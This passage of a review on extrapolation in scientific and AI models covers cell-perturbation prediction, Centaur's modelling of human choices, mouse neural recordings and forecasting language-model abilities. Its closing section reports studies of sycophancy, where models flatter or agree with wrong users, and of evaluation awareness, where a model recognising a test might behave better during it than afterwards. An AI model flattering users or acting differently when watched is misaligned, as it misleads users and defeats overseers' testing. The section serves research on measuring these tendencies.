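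Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used the linear model to compare sources of knowledge. It did little better with descriptions of genes from foundation models trained on large cell collections than with random descriptions. It consistently beat every other method when it used descriptions of perturbations from experiments in another cell line. This is a form of translocation, because those experiments had already perturbed the same genes in a different kind of cell.

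Several groups replied that the comparison depended too much on the choice of metric. Most perturbations strongly affect only a few genes, so a prediction of no change can have a small total error. If 10 genes out of 1,000 each change by 1 unit, predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10. A prediction that includes all 10 changes but has a typical error of 0.15 on every gene gives a total of 22.5, even though it clearly identifies the genes that respond.

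Miller and colleagues developed this criticism in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They tested 13 measures on 14 datasets to see whether each clearly separated a prediction that should score well from an uninformative one. Common measures, including squared error, often failed. On measures that passed, deep-learning models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

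However, complex models do not always score higher on a better measure. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues examined the ways perturbed cells differ from undisturbed ones that are common to many perturbations. A model can score well by predicting these shared differences without learning what is special about any one gene. On ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three established methods.

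The choice of test cases also matters. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented in 2026, found that simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations across nine datasets, which leaves little room for any other model to do better. The paper therefore calls the dispute ill-posed. The argument over record-breaking weather was similar, since the ranking of models there also changed with the score.

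Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *VCBench* that a model can score well on one measure and poorly on another. They tested nine models, three of them reference baselines, on one treatment applied to cells from new donors. All nine models' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with the measured changes in gene activity, but only about 35% of their picks for the 50 most responsive genes were correct. With new drugs, two models predicted the direction of change correctly about 81% of the time, but their predicted changes averaged less than 30% of the true size.

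### Perturbation data and model size

Much larger perturbation datasets have since become available, and some foundation models now clearly beat the baselines. Cole, Huizing and colleagues compared more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (2026). They too found no clear advantage on the small dataset of strengthened genes, but the differences were large on a dataset with more than 2,000 weakened genes in each of four cell lines.

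To predict the effect of weakening a gene, most of their models found the most similar genes in the training set and averaged those genes' measured effects. The foundation model only determined which genes were similar. In leukaemia cells, the best model closed 77% of the gap between the average baseline and the limit set by experimental error. A combination of many models reached that limit in two of the four cell lines. For drugs, combining models gave no such benefit.

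The ten best single descriptions of genes all came from existing biological knowledge, either networks of known interactions between genes or proteins, or databases and texts about what genes do. Biologists had learned some of this knowledge by experiment. Among models trained on undisturbed cells, larger versions did better, with sizes from 3 million to 100 million parameters, so scale helped somewhat even without interventional data in the model's own training.

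*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports a scaling law for Geneformer, trained on about 104 million human cells. But a model that predicts ordinary readings better may not predict perturbations better. *Evaluating the learnability of single-cell large language models on multiple tasks* found that large-scale training helped Geneformer and scGPT substantially in identifying cell types, but only slightly in predicting perturbations. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* reports consistent gains from scale up to 27 billion parameters. Its strong results on perturbations came after targeted further training, so they are not due to size alone.

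The most ambitious attempt to increase both size and interventional data is X-Cell, a 2026 model from Xaira Therapeutics. In *X-Cell*, Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues describe training on 25.6 million perturbed cells from 16 biological settings and a largest version with 4.9 billion parameters. They report correlations between predicted and measured changes up to five times those of earlier models. After further adjustment using unperturbed cells, the largest version also beat all baselines on human immune cells from several donors, a cell type that was not in its training data.

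It is unclear how much of X-Cell's lead over other models comes from its size, because X-Cell also has more perturbation data and uses interaction networks and gene descriptions as inputs. Comparing different sizes of X-Cell is more informative. Xaira Therapeutics trained five versions with 83 million to 3.1 billion parameters and found that the loss was proportional to N^−0.32, where N is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduced the loss to about 48% of its previous value. But this was the loss on the training data, so it does not measure how much size helps with an unfamiliar cell type.

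Other perturbation models have not improved so regularly. In *PerturbDiff* (2026), increasing a model's size or training computation did not consistently improve its predictions for immune cells. Additional interventional data can also make predictions worse. Mao and colleagues trained models on several experiments with the same leukaemia cell line and tested them on a separate study. Adding one experiment improved all six measures of performance, while adding another worsened all six. Adjusting the training data using undisturbed cells from each study raised the models' accuracy in predicting the direction of change from 57% to between 61% and 63%.

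Behaviour in new kinds of cell remains difficult to predict. *OCCAM* (2026), a model published in November, beat the other trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons across three cell lines, but it led in only 5 of the 12 when simple baselines were included. On stem cells measured by a different method from the training data, OCCAM and four other deep-learning models had average errors of 0.14 to 0.20. Simply predicting the average of undisturbed cells gave an error of 0.014.

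Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* that the main obstacle is a lack of variety in the biological settings the data cover. If so, another million cells from a familiar cell line will help less than a smaller experiment in a new one. X-Cell's results with new cell types are consistent with this view, since its data cover unusually many settings, but the model's size and extra inputs may also have helped.

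When a model is trained only on undisturbed cells, its data can contain no information about the effect of switching off a gene, as in the example of genes A and B. If the data also include perturbations of other genes, or of the same gene in other cells, the model has to generalise from related cases. Adding such data has improved predictions more clearly than increasing model size has. Better measures have overturned some early findings against deep learning, but they have also exposed errors in predicting which genes respond and how strongly.

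## Human and animal behaviour

A person's choices in a psychology experiment depend on processes that nobody can observe directly, such as memory, attention and the weighing of risks. A model trained on many people's choices can learn to predict new ones. But a new experiment may involve a mental process that the earlier experiments did not, and it is unclear whether the model's predictions will still be accurate.

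### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by training it further on a narrower dataset called Psych-101. This dataset contains transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript covers one participant's session. The researchers kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

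Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average loss per response was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice that the participant made. The average loss was 0.58 (56%) for Llama and 0.56 (57%) for specialised psychological models.

Because these tests used new participants but familiar experiments, Binz and colleagues added three tests that departed further from the training data. The first was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the Psych-101 version, a player picks a spaceship, lands on one of two planets and looks for treasure there. The second, Maggie's farm, added a third option to a task with two slot machines. The third used logic problems based on a law school admission test, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

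| Test | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Psychological model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed structure (third option) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logic problems) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The psychological models used parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in Psych-101. This worked badly for Maggie's farm, where random guessing among three options would give a loss of 1.10. Psych-101 had no similar experiment to fit for the logic problems.

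Centaur did best in every comparison, but some tests required less generalization than others. A new cover story leaves the task unchanged, so a model could pass by ignoring the story and following the choices and rewards. Psych-101 contains tasks with two options and tasks with more than three, so a task with three falls between cases in the training data. The logic problems differ more from Psych-101, though they probably resemble text on which Llama had already trained. Fine-tuning raised the typical probability of the correct prediction on the logic problems from 15% to 19%.

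Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games, and it predicted behaviour well in all of them. Minitaur, a version with 8 billion parameters, did nearly as well on data close to its training data but was less reliable on new experiments.

### What the predictions depend on

Critics suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in people's past choices without using the task. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times will often press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed nearly everything from the transcripts except the choices. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions, or replaced them with instructions that contradicted the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that these critics found Centaur kept most of its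 accuracy when given only past choices or no instructions. Each pair examined only four experiments.

The original paper contains some evidence that Centaur does not rely on a simple shortcut. In one test, it simulated a participant predicting other players' moves in economic games. It was 64% accurate when the other players were people, but only 35% accurate when they were an artificial agent whose moves had matching statistics. Real participants had shown the same difference.

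Oh and Gobet tested the objection more systematically. They removed information in stages from 32 experiments, of which 27 had a well-defined level of chance performance. They began by deleting the instructions. Next they hid the content of what participants saw and were told, replacing "85 points" with "some points", for example, but kept the layout of each trial. Finally, they left only the choices and a list of permitted answers. Their measure was

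retention = (chance loss − loss after removal) / (chance loss − original loss)

Retention is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it falls to chance. Across eight smaller models trained in the same way as Centaur, average retention was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content hidden and −0.26 with only the choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither past choices nor the layout of the trials can account for the models' accuracy.

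They also ran the tests on Centaur itself, and its losses varied greatly between experiments.

| Experiment | Full transcript | No instructions | Content hidden | Choices only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two rated products | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Two-step task (one version) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| Four slot machines with changing payouts | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.39 |
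| Turning over cards until deciding to stop | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Centaur needed the content to predict choices between products, but the choices alone were nearly enough in the card game, where players press one key repeatedly until they stop. A few experiments with very bad results lower the average retention. Centaur's losses on the 27 experiments imply a median retention of about 0.5 with the content hidden and about 0.25 with only the choices. The critics were partly right, since a good share of the accuracy in many experiments comes from past choices.

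A loss worse than chance shows that the model relied on the missing content and made confident mistakes without it. Past choices may still contain useful information, which a model trained only on choices might use better.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In one, participants picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order should not matter, and shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other, each offer of money now or later depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. Both results are as they should be, but two experiments are a small sample.

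### Model size inside and outside the training experiments

Oh and Gobet mainly wanted to find out how much model size matters. They fine-tuned fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Their main comparisons use eight of these, five from the Qwen3 family and three from the Llama family, because the other six differ in how much of a transcript they can process.

For new participants in the training experiments, the eight models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and Centaur had a loss of 0.524. These losses are averaged over 38 experiments, so they differ from the figures of Binz and colleagues. Fine-tuning reduced the loss by 0.188 on average, about ten times as much as choosing the largest model in a family instead of the smallest. A model with 600 million parameters could match Centaur if it had enough added parameters to train.

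Adding more participants also helped less each time. For the model with 14 billion parameters, four successive doublings of the data reduced the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so these figures do not measure the effect of using a greater variety of experiments.

Oh and Gobet then tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. The losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family had the lowest loss in that family. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size reduced the loss.

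| Family | Fine-tuned? | Reduction, training experiments | Reduction, new experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | No | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 | Yes | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama | No | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama | Yes | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the larger models' advantage on the training experiments but left most of it on new experiments. This is evidence against the view that scale helps only within the training range. Someone who tested the models only on new participants in the training experiments would have concluded that size hardly mattered.

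The benefit came specifically from training on people's step-by-step choices. Models fine-tuned for general reasoning or following instructions predicted Psych-101 no better than their starting models. Socrates, a model trained on a large collection of social science surveys, did worse than its starting model on several tasks. Its developers had trained it to predict how answers are distributed across a population, which is a different skill from predicting one participant's successive choices in a session.

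### What the new experiments have in common with the old

Many of the 18 experiments resemble those in Psych-101. Two are versions of the two-step task, five involve learning from repeated choices, as with slot machines, and three involve decisions such as whether to risk a loss. The other eight are more varied and include judging whether sentences are grammatical, interpreting hints in conversation, doing arithmetic, and the Stroop task, in which people must ignore what a coloured word means.

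The next table covers the 15 experiments with a clear chance level. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Kind of experiment | Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 14B, not fine-tuned | Centaur, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (2) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Two-step task (2) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Repeated choices (4) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
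| Language, attention and arithmetic (7) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Size helped most in the last group, which is the least like Psych-101. But the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.41 there without fine-tuning, so it had learned much of what it needed from ordinary text. Text is full of grammatical sentences, colour words and conversational hints. On tasks with an obvious right answer, a model can also predict most people's responses by giving that answer. The text may also have included descriptions of the published experiments.

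A larger language model has more knowledge from elsewhere to apply to the new experiment, whereas Kang and colleagues' video models had no other source of information about fast balls. The benefit of size here is therefore closer to translocation than to the extrapolation that the video models failed at. Fine-tuning on Psych-101 did not make up for missing knowledge. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the training experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones.

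Arithmetic was an exception to the good results in the last group. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The fourteen models had losses between 0.66 and 0.78, while Centaur's was 0.55. Centaur's greater size could explain its lower loss, but this is only one experiment. Averaged over all 15 experiments, Centaur's loss was 0.46 and the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.45.

None of this shows what the models would do in an experiment that involved a process missing from both Psych-101 and the original training text. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because psychologists have written about most of the effects they know. A more practical test would use familiar tasks with much larger gains or losses. Oh and Gobet note that nobody has established whether these models extrapolate reliably to outcomes more extreme than any in Psych-101.

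### Brain activity and behaviour in mice

Research on mice avoids the complication of text. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) trained models on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The mice watched films, pictures and artificial patterns while they stood or ran on a treadmill. The models had to predict the activity of chosen neurons from some combination of past brain activity, the activity of other neurons, the film and the animal's behaviour. They also had to infer the mouse's running speed, pupil size and direction of gaze from the mouse's brain activity over the same two seconds.

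The table gives correlations between predictions and measurements. A session is one recording of one mouse.

| Parameters | Sessions in training | Next second of activity, from past activity | The same, with the film | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 5 million | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 80 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

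More data improved every kind of prediction, and larger models gained more from it. Increasing model size helped up to 80 million parameters but hardly helped beyond that. Willeke and colleagues conclude that the amount of data, rather than model size, now limits the prediction of brain activity. They are more hopeful that larger models will predict behaviour better, because the largest models were still improving when training stopped.

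These are mostly tests within the training range. The researchers evaluated every model on held-out recordings from the same seven mice, and the training data included other recordings from all seven. OmniMouse learns separate parameters for each neuron, so it needs recordings from an animal before it can predict that animal's neural activity. Some tests used an amount of input that had not occurred in training, such as the activity of 16 or 2,048 other neurons when training had used 64, 256 or 1,024. Accuracy changed smoothly with the amount of input, but the mice were not doing anything new in these tests.

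The Sensorium 2023 competition provides a harder test, with a separate out-of-distribution track. The 80-million-parameter model scored 0.274 on that track and 0.313 on the main one, compared with 0.221 and 0.291 for the competition's winner. A 5-million-parameter version scored 0.263 and 0.295. The researchers trained the two versions differently, so the small gap between them does not measure the effect of size. All the behaviour in the study was spontaneous, and Willeke and colleagues say it is unclear whether their approach would work for more complex behaviour.

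### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A psychological theory explains a choice by proposing specific steps, such as comparing two products on the most important feature first, and researchers can test each step. Centaur predicts choices, but its parameters are not a theory of this kind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the idea that reproducing human behaviour indicates that a model's mechanisms resemble those of human thought, and calls for Centaur's training data to be examined more closely. Binz and colleagues leave the task of turning Centaur into a unified theory of the mind to future research.

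A strong predictor can still help improve a theory. Even a perfect theory would miss some choices because people are partly inconsistent, so a low score alone does not show that a theory is wrong. But if Centaur predicts choices that the theory gets wrong, those choices must follow some pattern that the theory lacks. Psychologists call the search for such cases scientific regret minimisation.

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. They turned this rule into a formal model and scored it on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. The rule scored 181.7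 and Centaur 72.5, where lower is better.

Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but a recommendation from a more reliable expert. Suppose only the best expert recommends product A, while the second and third best recommend B. The rule always predicts B, because B has more positive ratings. If each expert instead counts half as much as the one ranked just above, A wins by 1 to 0.75. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of these two ways of scoring, and the misfit fell to 71.7. The new model predicted about as well as Centaur, and researchers could still understand how it worked.

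Centaur was not trained on data from the participants in this example, but the experiment was in Psych-101. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how predictable behaviour is only in the kinds of experiment that the training data cover. If a new experiment involves a process that the model has not learned, the model's errors may look like human inconsistency. A theory that misses the same process could then match the model's accuracy and appear to explain everything that can be explained.

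## Forecasting a larger language model's skills from smaller ones

In the experiments with balls, storms and cells, a model had to predict cases that its training data did not cover. A researcher has a similar problem when predicting whether a planned, much larger language model will succeed at a task that several small ones all fail. A scaling law predicts the larger model's average loss fairly well. But when none of the small models has a skill, the researcher has no obvious curve to extend, so the forecast depends partly on why larger models gain new skills.

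### Why larger models learn rarer skills

Huang and colleagues trained language models on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. Each example consisted of two tokens from a set of 100, followed by the answer. In one task, the 100 tokens had a hidden order and the model had to compare the two it was given. In the other, the tokens stood for numbers and the model had to add them on a scale that wraps round, like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers held back half for testing, so a model could not pass by memorising.

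The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens. Task examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On the addition task, only the larger models went from memorising examples to applying the rule, and only when the examples were fairly frequent.

The rule that a network keeps the features with the highest utility (frequency times weight) determines how wide it must be to learn a rare task. Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and its features have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature with a weight of 1, so its utility is 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81 = 0.0122, and its tenth has 0.99/100 = 0.0099. A network with room for nine features therefore keeps only common-task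 features, while one with room for ten also keeps the rare feature. If the rare task were a hundred times rarer, the network would need room for 100 features to learn it.

A narrow network still makes many errors on common tasks. These errors cause large updates to the parameters it also uses for a rare task, and these updates overwrite its progress on that task. A wide network has already learned most of what the common tasks require, so they cause only small updates and its progress on the rare task accumulates.

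To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare examples the same but changed their spacing. A model might receive one example in every batch, or 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to higher loss on the task. Among the simplified networks, narrow ones lost nearly all their progress between rare examples, while wide ones kept much of it.

The researchers also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average was 0.10 for a language model with 20 million parameters, though it varied widely between batches. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it was less than 0.0001. Ordinary text therefore interfered much more with the small model's learning of the rare comparison task.

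More training does not fully make up for small size. In the scaling law, unlimited data removes the part of the loss due to limited data but leaves the part due to limited parameters. Adding more examples of the task to the training mix may work better, and Huang and colleagues suggest it could be cheaper than training a larger model. Their experiments covered only two artificial tasks and no models above 4 billion parameters.

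### Concepts that share space

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the benefit of size differently. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The width is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens. The number of mutually perpendicular directions cannot exceed the width, so a model with more concepts than that must either drop some or let their directions overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition.

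Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress and restore a set of features, using a setting that controls how much the features overlap. With little overlap, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the others occurred. With a lot of overlap, it stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. If the features' directions are well spread out, their average squared overlap is roughly 1/m, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss.

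Real language models appear to be in the second situation. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between tokens shrank roughly as 1/m, and the excess loss fell in proportion to m^−0.91. Width grows much more slowly than parameter count. In the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, those with ten times as many parameters were only about 2.5 times as wide. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the researchers expect this source of improvement to run out when a model's width equals its vocabulary size.

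The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If a larger model mainly reduces interference, smaller models should already have a weak form of the skill, which a careful test could detect. If a larger model instead makes room for features that smaller models discard, the smaller models may show no sign of the skill. Both accounts could be true of the same model. Liu and colleagues measured how models store individual tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues tested rules that relate tokens to one another. A model might store all 100 tokens of the comparison task and still not learn their order.

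Both accounts imply that size does not help with a skill that depends on a feature with no training examples. The feature's utility is still zero, and extra width reduces interference only among concepts that the data contain. However, a skill with no examples of its own can combine steps that each have many. A larger model may then acquire the skill by becoming more reliable at those steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

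In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models scored no better than chance while larger ones did well. They called the abilities that appeared this way emergent. The jumps worried people who wanted to forecast AI, because they seemed impossible to predict from a series of scores near zero. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the way a task was scored could create such a jump even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

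If a model gets each of a problem's ten steps right independently with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p^10. The table also gives the loss on the complete solution, −10 ln p.

| Success on each step | Whole problem correct | Loss on the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5.11 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.57 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.23 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.05 |

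A model that gets each step right 50% of the time has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems that each require ten correct steps. A researcher who looked only at final answers would probably conclude that the model had no ability. Grading each step, or measuring the loss on the correct solution, would reveal steady progress that the researcher could extrapolate.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole problem solved, because a model that succeeds 35% of the time is much more useful than one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. Schaeffer's argument shows that such a jump can be predictable if forecasters know which steps to measure.

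A score that gives credit for each step can also mislead. Suppose a model gets each of nine steps in a problem right 90% of the time but always fails the tenth because it has never learned the mechanism involved. Its average score per step is 81%, which looks close to success, but it never solves the problem, and improving on the other nine steps will not change that.

Later work found that some jumps in performance persist when researchers score the task differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite research that describes certain improvements as "stubbornly emergent". The original dispute therefore ended without a general rule, and researchers began counting how often task performance follows a curve they can extend to larger models.

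### How often performance follows a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. On 18 of them (39%), performance was close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or fell as the loss improved.

The pattern also depended on the study's design. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction in one project but followed a clean curve in another. The two projects used different model designs and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models had very similar losses, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models.

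Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. Measuring the loss on computer code instead reversed the order.

The 39% figure describes one set of models and tests, so it is not the chance that any given skill will be predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. More careful tuning of small models is likely to help. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how large each update should be. No scaling law for loss was visible when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but an accurate one emerged with 256, even though the smallest models had just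 4 million parameters.

Small models need careful tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have about a 28% chance of finding a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Too little tuning would make the small models look worse than they could be, which would distort the slope of the curve.

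Better loss curves help predict skills only if loss and skill are closely linked. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. Researchers could then compare models by loss alone, but they still would not know what abilities to expect at a loss no model has reached. The link between loss and skill can also fail, as it did early in training for Guo and colleagues' Rubik's Cube models.

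Some newer methods do not assume a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learned to forecast accuracy from the records of many openly available models. It uses a model's accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens, because averaging those losses hides useful information. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models not in its training data. However, the average error can be low even if the method misses a few sudden jumps.

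Small models may also show which skills a larger model will learn first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which different models learned roughly 100 tasks, counting a task as learned when the score passed a fixed threshold. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.86. It was 0.91 between Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and 0.72 between the smaller Pythia model and a 13-billion-parameter model from another family. Huang and colleagues' models learned the same task sooner when it was more frequent, which suggests one reason for the shared order. But a small model cannot show when a larger one will learn a skill that the small model never acquires.

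### When a curve can foresee a jump

A skill that appears suddenly may still begin with a small change in the loss. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a curve fitted to this early change could predict the rest. Their formula allows the loss to follow one trend, bend, and follow another. It can include several bends and account for model size, data, training time and other settings together.

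The experiment used the sparse parity task, which is well known for showing no visible progress early in training. Each input is a list of 40 binary digits, of which only four matter. The network has to predict whether the number of ones among those four is odd or even, without being given their positions. Any three of the relevant digits are no help in predicting the answer, because the fourth can always reverse it. There are 91,390 ways to choose four digits from 40, so the network has little to guide it until it starts to find the right combination.

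For the first few hundred training steps, neither the loss nor the error rate visibly improves. Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to data points that each averaged more than 100 training runs, and it accurately predicted the later fall in the loss. In another test, it predicted performance when several measures of scale were ten times larger at once.

The forecasts worked only when some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend. Caballero and colleagues confirmed this with a noise-free simulation of their formula. Noise in real measurements makes the distance from the bend matter even more.

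A simple case of their formula illustrates the difficulty. Let the loss after x training steps be

L(x) = (1 + (x/1000)^4)^(−1/4)

The loss starts at 1, bends downwards around step 1,000 and reaches 0.1 by step 10,000. Suppose random differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. The table shows how many runs a researcher must average for the early fall in loss to be as large as the noise in the average.

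| Training steps | Fall in loss so far | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000025 | 160,000 |
| 300 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 1 |

One run is enough to detect a change at step 500, but detecting it at step 100 would take more runs than anyone could carry out, even though the formula already implies the later fall. Predicting the fall's size and timing takes more evidence than detecting it, because many curves can share the same tiny early dip. The bound of Aguilar and colleagues describes the same trade-off between the size of a difference and the number of measurements needed to detect it.

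Researchers can repeat a small training run 100 times, but the largest language models are far too expensive for that. If a skill begins to affect the loss only at sizes where each developer trains a single model, noise may hide the early signs. The sparse parity data also contained everything the network needed to learn the rule. If a mechanism were entirely missing from training, the training loss would show no early dip, even with unlimited runs.

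### Flattery and awareness of being tested

Developers also want to forecast unintended behaviour such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the measurement of sycophancy to work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. It seems that researchers could extend this trend to the next model.

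Later studies have found trends in both directions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a study of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of image-and-text models, in which the rate of visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% at 7 billion parameters to 95.3% at 72 billion. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of the image-and-text models it tested, although one of the two types it counted did not rise steadily. Most of the models became less likely to defer to authority as they grew.

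*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell sharply with size among small open models that scored images of fantasy characters. The correlation between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed a model's answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive on average, but models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters varied widely in sensitivity.

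These studies use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. A model may agree with an opinion because it has correctly inferred what the user wants to hear, and larger models are likely to be better at this inference. It may also give an image an inflated score because it cannot judge the image well, and larger models are likely to make this mistake less often. A forecast for one kind of sycophancy therefore should not rely on the scaling curve for another.

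Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) examined 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, looking for a direction in each model's internal activations that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation improved with model size along a power law, and the paper proposed using this curve to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

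The evidence for the curve was weaker than one would expect from the number of models. The main analysis included five sizes of Gemma 3 but only one or two sizes of each other family. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, arguing that the models' training data might have included the test. Changing the prompt format substantially weakened the signal in one model, although its size stayed the same.

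Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within particular families. The table gives the best separation in each model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and how often the model answered correctly when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Parameters | Separation in internal values | Correct when asked |
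|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

The Qwen scores rise, fall and partly recover, while the Gemma 2 scores decline throughout. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions, but could not rule out that the training data discussed AI testing more generally. Manek concludes that no single power law fits all families. Only the Qwen result directly challenges the decision to exclude those models, because Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3, not Gemma 2.

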